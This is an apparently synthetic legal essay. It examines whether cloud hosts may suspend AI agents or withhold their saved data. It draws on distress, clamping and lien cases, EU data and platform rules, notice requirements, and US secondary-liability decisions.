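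Landlords, who rent out space as hosts do, once had a right to seize goods for unpaid rent that was much broader than the right over cattle. The official notes to the *Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007* describe how a landlord could take goods from the premises without going to court, then sell them or hold them until the tenant paid. The goods did not need to have caused any damage. Caroline Shea, a barrister, quotes the Law Commission's 1991 view that this was "wrong in principle" because it let creditors enforce debts outside the courts. Parliament abolished the right in England and Wales from 6 April 2014. Commercial landlords received a narrower procedure, which covers only rent, VAT and interest due under the lease, according to Solicitors Journal's *Commercial Rent Arrears Recovery replaces distress*. A host cannot use this procedure because a hosting contract is not a lease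 of premises.

### Wheel clamps

The 1971 Act left the old remedy in place for objects, and in the 1990s English judges had to decide whether that remedy covered parked cars.

David Arthur left his car in a private car park in Truro after seeing a sign that threatened clamping and a £40 release fee. Thomas Anker, who worked for a security firm, clamped the car. Arthur refused to pay, and that night he came back and removed the car and the clamps. He and his wife then sued Anker and lost. *Wheelclamping on private land was lawful* (Magrath, 1995) reports that they had to pay Anker £660, partly for the clamps and partly because Arthur's wife had assaulted him.

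The Court of Appeal decided *Arthur v Anker* (1995) on consent. By parking after he saw the sign, Arthur had accepted both the clamp and the demand for money, provided the fee was reasonable. The clamper also had to release the car promptly once the owner offered to pay, and the owner needed a way to make that offer.

Two of the three judges thought that distress damage feasant would not have justified the clamp. As Elliott sets out, Sir Thomas Bingham found no evidence of actual damage, and a technical trespass was not enough. He would have accepted evidence that the car kept out someone entitled to the space. He also objected that a flat fee was not compensation for any particular loss, and that clamping kept the car in the space it was wrongly occupying, which he called a "self-inflicted wound". Lord Justice Hirst saw no reason to require proof of damage for this remedy, since a landowner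 can sue for trespass without it.

The objection that holding something harms the holder would be weaker for a host, because a suspended agent stops using the processor and takes up only some storage. The other two objections apply to a host in full.

A warning sign does not always establish consent to clamping. Marina Vine felt ill while driving in east London, pulled into a private parking bay and left her car for three or four minutes while she vomited. She returned to find it clamped. The warning sign was about ten feet up a wall, and a parked Range Rover hid it from anyone in a driver's seat. In *Vine v London Borough of Waltham Forest* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that clamping even a trespassing car is a trespass unless its owner consented to the risk of clamping. Vine had not seen the sign, so she got back the £105 fee and a £3.68 card charge.

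The operator of an intruding agent has at least as good an argument as Vine, since the operator has probably not seen the host's terms. A customer's argument is weaker, because clicking "accept" normally binds people to terms they have not read.

Courts have also disagreed about whether the cost of removing a car can count as the damage. New Zealand's High Court thought so in *Jamieson's Tow & Salvage v Murray* (1984), but the majority in *Arthur* doubted it. In *AAE v ZZV* (2012), a referee in New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal ordered a towing company to refund $250 to a man who had stayed chatting outside a food court after it closed. The referee reasoned that a company cannot create the damage by deciding to tow. California's Supreme Court refused to count Intel's blocking costs in *Hamidi* for much the same reason. A host could therefore cite refunds it paid to other customers as damage,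 but it might not be able to count the hours its staff spent suspending the agent.

The referee also faulted the signs for not stating the release fee, because a driver cannot accept the risk of paying an unknown sum.

Since October 2012, section 54 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* has made it a crime in England and Wales to clamp, tow or block in a vehicle without lawful authority, if the aim is to stop the driver from taking it away. The driver's consent no longer counts as lawful authority, except when a fixed barrier keeps the car in. According to the official notes, someone who moves an obstructing car a short distance to clear an entrance commits no offence if they do not mean to keep it from the driver. Scotland needed no new statute because its courts had already treated clamping for payment as theft in *Black v Carmichael* (1992).

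The ban covers only motor vehicles, but it followed years of complaints about excessive fees and unclear signs. A judge considering a similar power for hosts would probably know that history.

### Whether a host can hold data

An agent's saved state fits some of the old conditions better than others.

| Condition for holding a stray cow | An agent's saved state |
|---|---|
| It is on the land wrongfully | True of an intruding agent, but a customer's agent normally has permission |
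| The occupier catches it there | True if the agent is still on the host's machines, though copies may exist elsewhere |
| Nobody is using or controlling it | Doubtful while the agent is running |
| It has harmed the occupier or threatens to | True of an overload, but not of an attack that harms only outsiders |
| The occupier can take possession of it | Not in England, because data is not a physical thing |

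The English authority for the last row is *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a case about a lien. A lien lets someone who already holds another person's goods keep them until the owner pays for work done on them, as a mechanic may keep a car until the customer pays for its repair. Datateam published magazines, and Your Response maintained its database of subscribers. They disagreed about the quality of the work, and their contract did not cover how to hand the database back. Your Response would not release the database until Datateam paid, which Datateam refused to do until it had access.

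A district judge allowed the lien by analogy with paper records. Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* explains why the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, though Lord Justice Moore-Bick had some sympathy for it. A lien requires possession, and controlling a database is not the same as possessing it, because information is not a physical object apart from the medium that stores it. Moore-Bick thought any change was a matter for Parliament. Lord Justice Davis worried that a new lien would lower other creditors' priority in an insolvency.

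Gowling WLG's *I want my data back* notes that Your Response also lacked exclusive control of the database, because Datateam had password access to it during the contract. A host whose customer can still log in would have the same problem. Your Response had itself broken the contract by refusing to supply a copy, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Distraint also depends on possession, so a host would probably fail for the same reason. Possessing the disk would not help, because the host already owns it and the customer is asking only for the information on it. If the customer owns the server and the host provides only the building and electricity, the host does have a physical thing it can hold. But the server is there with the host's permission, so the host would still need a contract or a statute to justify keeping it.

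### The 2025 Act and American law

The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removed one of the obstacles in *Datateam*. English law had divided personal property into physical things and rights that a person can enforce by suing, such as debts. Under the Act, a digital thing can be property even if it is neither. The Act makes it easier to own a bitcoin, but it probably does not let a host hold an agent's files until someone pays.

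Ordinary files may not qualify as property even now. *Three Months On* (Vora 2026) describes the rivalry test that courts have used for digital assets, under which a thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it prevents someone else from using it the same way. Only one person at a time can control a bitcoin, but a host and its customer can each have a complete copy of an agent's saved state. Any cryptocurrency an agent holds may therefore be property while its saved state is not.

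Ownership also does not settle who can possess a digital thing. In *Yuen v Li* (March 2026), a man alleged that his former wife had taken more than 2,323 bitcoin from him. The High Court accepted that bitcoin is property but struck out his claims for trespass to goods and for conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's goods as one's own, because both require interference with a physical thing. *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation* (McCay, 2026) adds that the Act does not specify what rights the owner of such an asset has. A host that wanted a lien would have to persuade a court to create a new one.

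American law can be more favorable to the customer. Louis Thyroff sold insurance for Nationwide, using a computer system he leased from the company. Nationwide copied everything on the system to its own computers daily, including his personal emails. In September 2000, Thyroff learned that Nationwide had cancelled his contract. The next day, the company took back the system and cut him off from all his records. A federal appeals court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether he could sue for conversion of electronic data. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co.* (2007), the court unanimously answered that he could.

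Thyroff could sue even though Nationwide owned the computers, just as a host owns the machines on which it locks up a customer's data. But the ruling covered only records that were "indistinguishable from printed documents", as quoted in Legal Newsline's *New York High Court answers conversion question*. An agent's reports and spreadsheets would probably qualify. A snapshot of its working memory is less certain to qualify, because nobody would print one. The court gave owners a claim for lost data but gave nobody a lien over it, so *Thyroff* does not support the argument a host might make, that data can be held like paper because it can be taken like paper.

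### Clauses that withhold data

Property law does not give a host the right to withhold data until it is paid, but the host can try to get that right by contract. SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* (2014) notes that, after *Datateam*, a supplier and client can still agree that the supplier may withhold a database until the client pays.

Such a clause can be easy to miss. *A Hacker or Your Cloud Provider*, by the law firm Foley, gives the example of a clause that lets the customer download its data "on payment of all relevant fees". A host could then refuse over one unpaid penny, even if the customer disputed the charge in good faith. Foley reports that these clauses were common in technology contracts 20 to 30 years ago, fell out of use, and have reappeared in some cloud agreements. For years, AWS's standard agreement let customers retrieve their content after termination only if they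 had paid everything due.

Foley accepts that hosts need a right to suspend, because a customer can endanger their systems. It sees no comparable reason to withhold data, since doing so serves only as leverage, and advises customers to insist on an unconditional right to copy their data during the contract and for about 30 days afterwards. A small foreign customer can vanish without paying, and suing it abroad would cost more than the debt, but a deposit or a card on file would solve that problem with less harm than withholding data.

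The wording also matters, because "fees" means the price of the service and probably excludes compensation for damage. "All amounts due" is broader, but a disputed damage claim is arguably not due until the customer admits it or a court decides it.

A host could instead set a fixed charge for any outage an agent causes. In 2009 Elliott argued that English courts would not enforce a charge that exceeded a genuine estimate of the loss. The UK Supreme Court relaxed that rule in *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), upholding an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and the sum was not extravagant. A fixed charge for an outage might be enforceable for the same reasons, but it would not by itself entitle the host to keep the customer's files.

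### Rights to get data back

In the European Union, two regulations make such clauses hard to use. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a host that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must delete or return it when the service ends, as the customer chooses. The host may keep a copy if EU or national law requires it, but not because a bill is unpaid. The UK has kept the same rules. They cover only personal data, so they would protect a saved state containing conversations with shoppers but not one containing only chess positions.

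The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also covers data that is not personal. It gives cloud customers in the EU a right to move to another provider or to their own machines, and the contract must give them at least 30 days after the move to retrieve their data. Hosts may not impose contractual or technical obstacles to switching, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it. The Act does not expressly deal with customers who owe money, but a host would have a weak argument that requiring payment first is an ordinary commercial term, because the Act bans such obstacles.

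The Data Act's right covers data the customer put in or generated by using the service, but not the host's trade secrets. It should cover an agent's files. If a memory snapshot works only with the host's software, the host might be able to withhold the parts that reveal how that software operates.

The United States has no general equivalent, though some industries have their own rules. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services has advised that a company storing patient records for a hospital may not block the hospital's access to them during a payment dispute.

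### Evidence and restarts

A host may have reasons other than payment to keep an agent's data. In American litigation, a company that expects a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic evidence, so wiping the container could hurt the host's own case. This justifies keeping a copy but rarely justifies refusing to give the customer one, because a host, unlike a farmer holding a single cow, can usually keep the data and return it too. If the host keeps personal data for its own claim, it becomes responsible for that use under EU law and should keep no more than it needs.

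A host that fears another attack can refuse to restart the agent on its machines, relying on its suspension clause or its right to protect its property. It can still hand over the files, unless they contain something the customer should not have, such as stolen passwords or another company's records. In that case, the host can remove those items first or ask a court what to do with them.

If a host says it is holding an agent's saved state for safety but would release it as soon as the customer paid, it is holding the state for payment, because payment does not make the agent any safer.

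### An agent that causes $8,000 of damage

Suppose a customer's agent is rewriting 40,000 product descriptions when it gets stuck in a loop and floods a shared storage system. The host suspends the agent under the contract, refunds $5,500 to other customers, and spends $2,500 on staff time to find and stop it. The customer wants the saved state back because redoing the work would cost $30,000.

Distress damage feasant would not help the host in England, because the agent was there with permission and its state is not a physical thing. Even if a court extended the remedy to data, the host might recover only the $5,500, since *Arthur* makes it doubtful that the remedy covers the cost of removal. The host could not also recover $1,000 from an incident the month before. Under the 1971 Act, an occupier likewise may not hold livestock for damage from earlier straying.

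If the customer offered the full amount, the host would have to release the state immediately. If the customer disputed the amount, the fair solution, similar to replevin, would be to let it pay $8,000 into an account that neither side controls, take its files, and argue about the money afterwards. Without that option, the customer might pay a doubtful claim of $8,000 just to avoid losing $30,000.

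A clause that let the customer retrieve its data only after paying "fees" would probably not cover this damage if the customer had paid its monthly bills. A broader clause might work against an American business customer, but in New York the host would risk a conversion claim if it misread the clause. In the EU, the Data Act would probably require the host to let a customer moving to another provider retrieve its data. Later sections cover what the host would owe for wrongly refusing.

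The host's claim would be even weaker if the agent had done the $8,000 of damage to an outsider. The old remedy protected the occupier whose land the cow had damaged, and a host has no general authority to hold its customer's files until the customer compensates an outsider.

The host's safest course is to copy the saved state and the logs, give the customer the saved state, and send a bill for $8,000. If the customer refuses to pay, the host can sue for breach of contract. In England, a claim of that size would normally go to the small claims track, which handles most money claims up to £10,000 and does not require a lawyer.

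## The view that notice and review must come first

A host that stops an agent acts as judge in its own dispute. It decides what the agent did and whether the contract forbids it, and it often cuts the customer off before the customer has heard the accusation. Some people accept this only in an emergency. They argue that at other times the host should warn the customer, explain its complaint and let someone else review the decision before acting on it.

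The argument is strongest when the customer depends on the service. Foley gives the example of a doctor who needs an emergency patient's records and finds that the provider has suspended the hospital's access. The hospital can sue later, but that will not help the patient. Dependence also gives the host leverage, because a business that cannot survive a week offline may give in to a demand it could have defeated in court.

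American law has faced versions of this problem with landlords, lenders and software vendors, and it has treated them quite differently.

### Landlords who change the locks

Kathleen Berg ran a restaurant in Osseo, Minnesota, in a building leased from Rodney Wiley. The lease let Wiley retake the building if she broke its terms. In June 1973 his lawyer accused her of remodelling without written permission and keeping an unclean kitchen, and gave her two weeks to finish eight items of work. On the last day she closed the restaurant and put up a sign saying it was being remodelled. She said she saw Wiley that night hanging from the awning and looking through the window. The police and the sheriff persuaded both sides to leave things alone until they could consult lawyers on Monday. On Monday, while she was out, Wiley returned with a police officer and a locksmith and had the locks changed.

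In *Berg v. Wiley* (1978), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a jury's award to Berg, a locked-out tenant, of $31,000 for lost profits and $3,540 for lost belongings. It did so although no court had decided whether Berg had broken the lease. Under the state's old rule, a landlord with a right to the premises could retake them peaceably. The judges thought this lockout was not peaceable, because Berg's absence was the main reason no fight had broken out. They abandoned the old rule for future cases, noting that at least 16 states already required landlords to go to court. LawHelpMN's *Lock outs and Shut Offs are Illegal* (2024) states the same rule for Minnesota tenants.

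The court's main reasons were that lockouts lead to violence and that a landlord could recover the premises through a summary procedure in as little as three to ten days. If a tenant was about to destroy the building, the landlord could seek an emergency order and call the police.

The argument from a quick court procedure applies to hosting when the host can wait, as in a billing dispute or a minor breach of the acceptable use policy. It does not help much during an attack, because ten days is longer than the whole July intrusion lasted.

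A hosting customer may have more in common with a household that buys electricity. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a city-owned utility had repeatedly cut off a family during a billing dispute. The US Supreme Court called utility service "a necessity of modern life" and held that the utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before cutting them off. But the ruling rests on the constitutional right to due process, which restrains governments. Four years earlier, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, the Court had refused to apply that right to a privately owned utility. A customer of a private cloud company would face the same obstacle.

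### Lenders who repossess or disable

Lenders have kept much more of their freedom. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted with variations, covers loans secured on particular property, such as a truck. Section 9-609, published by the New York State Senate as *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, lets a lender take the property after a default, or "render equipment unusable" without removing it. The lender can do either without going to court if it does not breach the peace.

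A lender need not warn the borrower before repossessing, according to papers prepared for a law-reform committee in November 2001 and hosted by the law firm Steptoe. The loan agreement doesn't have to mention the right to repossess either. The code leaves "breach of the peace" undefined, so judges have worked out its meaning case by case. A lender that breaches the peace may be liable for conversion or trespass, as Business Law Today's *Remedies Outside the Box* explains.

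Disabling a machine in place is a lot like suspending a container. The peace test gives the borrower very little protection here, because a remote command probably won't start a fight the way a tow truck in the driveway might, even if it stops a combine harvester mid-harvest.

Most of the borrower's protection comes after the lender takes the property. The borrower can get it back by paying the debt, and the lender must usually give notice before selling it. The lender has a right to the property because the borrower pledged it in advance, but a host's customer has not normally pledged its data. Section 9-609 therefore supports withdrawing the host's own machines better than it supports keeping the customer's files.

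### Software vendors who switch off programs

By the 1980s a software vendor could switch off a customer's program over a telephone line. In October 1990, during a payment dispute with the cosmetics company Revlon, Logisticon disabled the software that ran Revlon's warehouses and halted shipments for about three days. Revlon sued, but the companies settled, so no court ruled on whether Logisticon had exceeded its rights.

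The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did rule in *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* (1991). Farrell, which sold farm equipment, licensed software from ADP, a computer services company, and fell well behind on its fees. On 30 June 1987 ADP warned that it would end service on 8 July unless Farrell paid, and on 8 July it switched the software off. Farrell then paid what it owed, and ADP promptly switched it back on.

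Judge Doty rejected all of Farrell's claims, which included extortion, trespass and nuisance. The licence allowed ADP to cancel on default, so the shutdown was a lawful use of a contractual right and could not be extortion. The trespass claim failed because the statute covered products of the soil, such as timber and hay. The nuisance claim failed because Farrell had suffered no injury to an interest in land.

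ADP gave eight days' warning, a reason and an obvious way to fix the problem, and it restored the service quickly. But the decision rested on the contract, so it does not establish that a vendor must do the same if its contract lets it act without warning.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a proposed model law meant to give the states uniform rules on software licences, would have gone further. The version in the Steptoe papers banned remote shutdowns of mass-market software. For other software, section 816 allowed them only if the customer had separately agreed to that specific term and had named a person to receive warnings. The vendor then had to give that person 15 days' notice, describe the breach and provide a contact for discussing it. A vendor that skipped the notice could be liable for the customer's wider business losses even if the licence excluded them.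 Even with notice, a vendor could not shut down software if it had reason to know that doing so would seriously harm public health or safety.

The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, doubted that 15 days was enough. The notice had to reach the right lawyer, who then had to understand the dispute, hire local counsel and get a hearing. Some courts could not schedule a hearing that quickly. Virginia, one of two states that enacted UCITA, allows 45 days under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*.

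Other critics did not want vendors to have this power at all. One proposal in the Steptoe papers would have banned it, and another would have required a judge's permission. But according to the committee's papers, section 816 limited a power that vendors already had, and a ban might hurt small developers. Opposition continued, and in 2002 the commissioners responsible for UCITA voted to make the act more acceptable to its opponents, according to *The Politics and Promise of UCITA*. In 2003 the Nevada Legislature considered a bill that appears to follow the amended text. It replaces the whole procedure with the sentence "Electronic self-help is prohibited." Under the bill, a vendor could ask for an expedited court hearing instead, and the parties could not waive the ban before a breach.

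Even the ban would have done little for a hosting customer. The Nevada bill exempts access contracts, under which either side may cut off the other's access after a material breach or whenever the agreement allows it. Virginia has the same rule in the Code of Virginia's *Discontinuing access* (2000). Its *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) defines an access contract as one for electronic access to another person's "information processing system", which seems to describe cloud hosting quite well. The state's section on *Cancellation* lets a party cancel access rights without notice. So a Virginia vendor must wait 45 days before disabling a program on a customer's computer, but a host may be able to stop the same program on its own computer immediately.

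This follows the old distinction between interfering with someone else's property and withdrawing one's own. The distinction seems rather artificial to the customer, whose payroll doesn't run in either case. It probably matters less every year as more software moves from customers' machines to hosts'.

The Nevada bill did protect the customer's data. When a contract ended, a party holding the other's information had to make commercially reasonable efforts to return it or keep it until the other gave instructions.

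Virginia also treats built-in limits separately from shutdowns after a breach. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* covers an "automatic restraint", a device meant to prevent use that breaks the contract or the law. A published cap on an agent's outgoing requests works similarly. The customer knew the limit in advance, so the host has less need to give a warning each time its system enforces it.

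### What EU law requires

The EU's main rules are in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers companies that transmit or store information for others. The Act protects customers in the EU even if the host is American. It treats a cloud company that stores customers' information as a hosting service. An *online platform*, such as a social network or a marketplace, is a hosting service that also spreads its users' information to the public. A cloud company does not become a platform just by hosting one.

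| Article | What it requires | Ordinary cloud host | Online platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain restrictions in the terms, and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately | Yes | Yes |
| 17 | Give a statement of reasons for a restriction | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Run a free complaints system, open for at least six months after a decision | No | Yes, unless it is a small company |
| 23 | Suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning | No | Yes, unless it is a small company |

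Article 17 applies when a host suspends or ends a service or an account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms. The host must tell the customer what the restriction is, how long it lasts, which facts and which law or contract term it is based on, whether the host used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. If the host has the customer's electronic contact details, it must provide all this by the date the restriction takes effect. Google's standard clause, under which Google gives reasons for an immediate suspension if the customer asks, would therefore not be enough on its own.

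But Article 17 does not require a warning or create a right to appeal. A platform's user can complain under Article 20, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. An ordinary cloud customer may have only the host's voluntary appeals process and a lawsuit, even though losing its servers could hurt it far more than losing a post would hurt a platform's user.

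Article 23 requires a platform to consider how much illegal content the user provided, how serious it was and, if possible, what the user intended. A cloud host could sensibly use the same factors to distinguish an agent that follows its user's instructions from one that departs from them, but the article does not require it to.

The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 is more demanding. Article 4 requires a platform to give a business reasons before or at the moment of a suspension, and 30 days' notice with reasons before ending a service completely. The platform must also give the business a chance to clarify the facts, and must reinstate it without undue delay if the decision turns out to be wrong. The regulation covers services that help businesses reach consumers, such as app stores and marketplaces, so it could protect a developer who sells AI agents to consumers through an online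 store, but it does not generally protect a customer renting a server.

Article 13 of the Data Act is more promising for cloud customers. It makes some unfair terms unenforceable if one business imposes them on another. A term is presumed unfair if it lets the stronger business end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, or stops the weaker one from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. Whether notice is too short depends partly on how easily the customer could switch to a comparable service and how much the termination would cost it.

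The article covers only terms about access to data and its use, and about liability and remedies for data-related obligations. A clause that locks a customer out of its files seems to qualify, but a clause that only stops a processor may not. A term also counts as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and could not influence it, so a start-up that clicked "accept" without asking for changes might lose the article's protection. The rule covers contracts made after 12 September 2025 and will extend to some older long-term contracts in September 2027.

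The EU amendments that took effect in July 2026 changed the AI Act but left these duties as they were. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed repealing the platform-to-business regulation while keeping some provisions for several years because other laws refer to them. Anyone relying on that regulation should check whether the repeal has become law. England has no general equivalent of Article 17 for cloud hosts.

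### Whether an agent's conduct counts

The Digital Services Act was written mainly with posts, videos and product listings in mind. Article 17 applies only if the customer's *information* is illegal or against the host's terms, but a host usually stops an agent because of what the agent is doing.

The article arguably still applies. The Act defines illegal content to include information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity". An agent's attack scripts, stolen passwords and instructions are information stored on the host's machines. If the host suspends a container because it found them, it has restricted the service because of information.

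The argument is much weaker if the host only measured traffic. Suppose an agent sends ten times as many requests as the contract allows, and each one is harmless. The host would object to that volume whatever the requests contained. A court could reasonably conclude that Article 17 does not apply. The EU's courts do not appear to have settled the question.

Oddly, Article 17 may protect a customer less when the misbehaving agent belongs to an intruder. A customer who stored attack tools for its own agent would probably be entitled to reasons, because the tools are information the customer provided. If an intruder put the same tools in the container, the innocent customer might not be entitled to reasons, because it did not provide the tools. The host usually owes the intruder's operator nothing under the article either, since it doesn't know how to contact the operator.

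A host would be unwise to build its procedures around these distinctions. Writing a short explanation takes far less work than arguing about whether a password was "provided" by the customer, and the host needs a record of its reasons anyway in case somebody sues.

### The case for acting first

People who favour quick action can reply that these histories mostly concern money or a private disagreement. ADP itself bore the cost of waiting eight days for payment, but if a host waits that long while an agent copies a company's files, a third party is harmed. The recorded July campaign lasted less than five days, so a host bound by a 15-day notice period could not have acted against the intruders until long after they had finished.

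A warning can also give a customer who ordered an attack time to move the agent to another host or erase the evidence.

They can add that laws requiring notice usually make room for emergencies. This is broadly right, but the wording varies a great deal.

| Rule | What normally comes first | What changes in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| *Berg v. Wiley* | Court proceedings | A faster court order and help from the police, but still no self-help |
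| UCC section 9-609 | Nothing, if the lender keeps the peace | No exception needed |
| Virginia, disabling licensed software | 45 days' notice | No exception for the vendor, and a danger to the public forbids the shutdown |
| Virginia, cancelling a contract | Notice of cancellation | No notice needed if delay threatens "material harm or loss to the aggrieved party" |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | No advance warning, but reasons by the date of the restriction | No exception needed |
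| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 4 | 30 days' notice of termination | A shorter period if the law requires it, for an "imperative reason" under national law, or after repeated breaches |
| Data Act, Article 13 | Reasonable notice of termination | Shorter notice for "serious grounds" |

Virginia's exception for cancellation protects only the party cancelling. If an agent attacked a distant hospital from a host's machines, the host would have to argue that it faced harm itself, perhaps from a lawsuit. This matters little in Virginia because the host could cut off access without notice anyway, but a contract that copied the wording would leave outsiders unprotected. "Serious grounds" is vaguer and should cover an attack on anyone. Danger to the public can also prevent a cutoff. Under Virginia's software rule, a vendor may not switch off a hospital's program over a breach, however much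 notice it gives.

*Berg* is the most difficult case for people who favour speed, because it requires a landlord to go to court even in an emergency. Minnesota could insist on this because a court order would usually arrive before the building suffered serious damage. An order against an agent would often arrive too late to prevent the harm. Lichtman's point about inadequate official remedies explains why the landlord must go to court first and why a host often need not.

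The table also suggests that the two sides disagree less about suspension than it first seems. Both EU laws with long notice periods require them for ending the contract, not for a temporary halt. The standard terms of AWS and Google make a similar distinction. A host that isolates an agent immediately and leaves the dispute over the account for later would satisfy most of these rules.

### A common minimum

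Together, these rules support four protections: a warning where possible, reasons, an appeal and a way to recover data. None of these laws alone gives all four to every cloud customer. In the United States, they depend mostly on the contract. Foley advises customers to negotiate for prior notice, a chance to fix the problem, an objective standard for suspension and immediate reinstatement once the problem is over.

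A host can warn the customer before cutting off an agent if it can limit the harm in the meantime and the customer is unlikely to misuse the time. If an agent is collecting web pages too fast, the host can throttle it and email the customer. If the agent is breaking into a bank's systems, the host can send the email as it cuts the connection. The email should go to an address that somebody reads at night. UCITA's requirement of a named contact was a good idea for this reason, though few states adopted the act.

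The host should give reasons specific enough for the customer to check. "Your account violated our policy" is little use to a customer running 300 agents. The host should identify the container, the times, the type of traffic and the contract term, and say whether a person or an automated system made the decision. It may have to leave out details that would help an attacker or reveal a victim's private information.

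An appeal should go to a person who did not make the original decision and who can restore the service. Article 20 allows a generous six months for filing a complaint, but a customer whose shop is offline needs an answer the same day. If the host has only isolated the agent, the reviewer can examine it as it was and perhaps restore some of its connections while the dispute continues.

The customer also needs a copy of its data, even if the host was right to stop the agent, because it may have to move its business elsewhere or prove that the agent was harmless.

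When an agent intrudes into a customer's container, the host has both the customer and the agent's operator to consider. The host can offer the customer all four protections, but it may not be able to offer the operator any of them until it learns who the operator is. It can still keep a copy of what the agent stored in case someone with a legitimate claim comes forward.

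## The view that a host must act

Some people think the law should require, not merely allow, hosts to stop certain agents. A host with a clear right to stop an agent can still leave it running, because the customer is paying, the victim is a stranger, and an eviction may lead to a complaint or a lawsuit.

Their main argument is that the host may be the only party able to act in time. In July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first whose agents were attacking, but Modal could have cut off the container if it had noticed them. The argument is weaker when the victim can protect itself by blocking a single address, or when the model provider has already spotted the attack in its own logs.

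Perez describes a death that shows why a right to intervene may not be enough. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. McCluskey died ten days later. Perez also notes that stopping an escalator for no reason can injure the people on it.

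American and English law generally do not require bystanders to rescue strangers. A host is more closely connected to the danger than a bystander is, because it operates the machine the agent runs on and earns money from it. Even so, courts have been reluctant to hold companies responsible for what their customers do.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

A victim who sued a host today would probably argue that the host helped the attacker by continuing to serve it. A similar argument failed at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for Islamic State had killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal statute that imposes liability on anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services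 and did too little to remove it.

The justices unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and the relatives could not connect those services to this attack. The complaint rested mainly on the companies' failure to act ("passive nonfeasance"), but the relatives had identified no duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for illicit ends.

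The Court did not rule out such a duty in other cases. It said the claims "might have more purchase" if an independent duty in tort had required the companies to remove the group's content (quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy). But it added that even this duty would not have turned the companies' distant inaction into knowing and substantial assistance (text reproduced by CYRILLA, a digital-rights database). A host's inaction may be less distant, because an attacking agent may be running on the host's own computers, whereas Islamic State did not carry out the shooting on Twitter's.

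Section 318 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts might supply the missing duty. It requires someone who lets another person use their land or chattels to take reasonable care to prevent that person from intentionally harming others. The duty applies if the one who gave permission is present, knows they can control the user, and knows or should know that control is necessary. A host lets customers use its machines and can stop a container in seconds, but a court would have to decide whether a company that monitors a data centre remotely is "present". The section also fits obedient agents much better than other kinds, because a stray agent's customer intends no harm and an intruder never had the host's permission to use the machine. No court appears to have applied the section to cloud hosting.

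### Cox v. Sony

In 2026 the Supreme Court made it even harder to hold a company liable for its customers' conduct, at least in copyright law. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent more than 163,000 notices of suspected music piracy to Cox, an internet provider. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes Cox's 13-strike policy, which began with polite requests and ended with termination. In those two years Cox terminated 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

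On 25 March 2026 the Court held that Cox was not liable. Under the new rule, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider contributes to a customer's infringement only if it intends its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising to pirates, or tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve an account that the provider knows is used to infringe is not enough.

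Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but wanted to preserve claims for aiding and abetting. They would have let courts sometimes infer intent from what a provider knew. In their view Cox knew too little, because it could not tell from a notice about one connection who in a household, hospital or university had downloaded the music. That reasoning would help an AI agent's host less, because the host can usually trace an attack to a single container.

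Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder loses contact with the buyer after the sale, but an internet provider keeps dealing with each subscriber and may later learn what that subscriber is doing. A host's relationship with its customer is even closer, because the customer's program runs on the host's own machine.

The decision has already ended most of the record companies' campaign against internet providers. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the companies have dropped their similar cases against other providers, and that RCN is asking a court to dismiss what it calls the last one. On 6 April the Supreme Court also set aside a ruling against another provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider it.

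*Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, so it does not decide whether a host is liable for helping an agent break into a bank. The majority was unwilling to extend liability under that Act beyond what Congress had written into it, but state judges develop much of tort law themselves and have less reason for such restraint. Under section 876 of the Restatement, a person can be liable for giving substantial assistance to conduct they know to be wrongful. A host that keeps a container running after seeing proof of an attack arguably gives such assistance. The host would reply that the rule does not cover renting out a processor on ordinary terms, and after *Taamneh* and *Cox* many judges would probably agree. The host might also invoke Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from some claims over other people's content, though breaking into a computer is hard to describe as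 content.

### Passive service and knowing help

American courts have treated companies quite differently depending on how they responded to complaints.

| Company | What it knew or heard | What it did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Google and Twitter | Islamic State used their services | Served it on the same terms as everyone else | Not liable |
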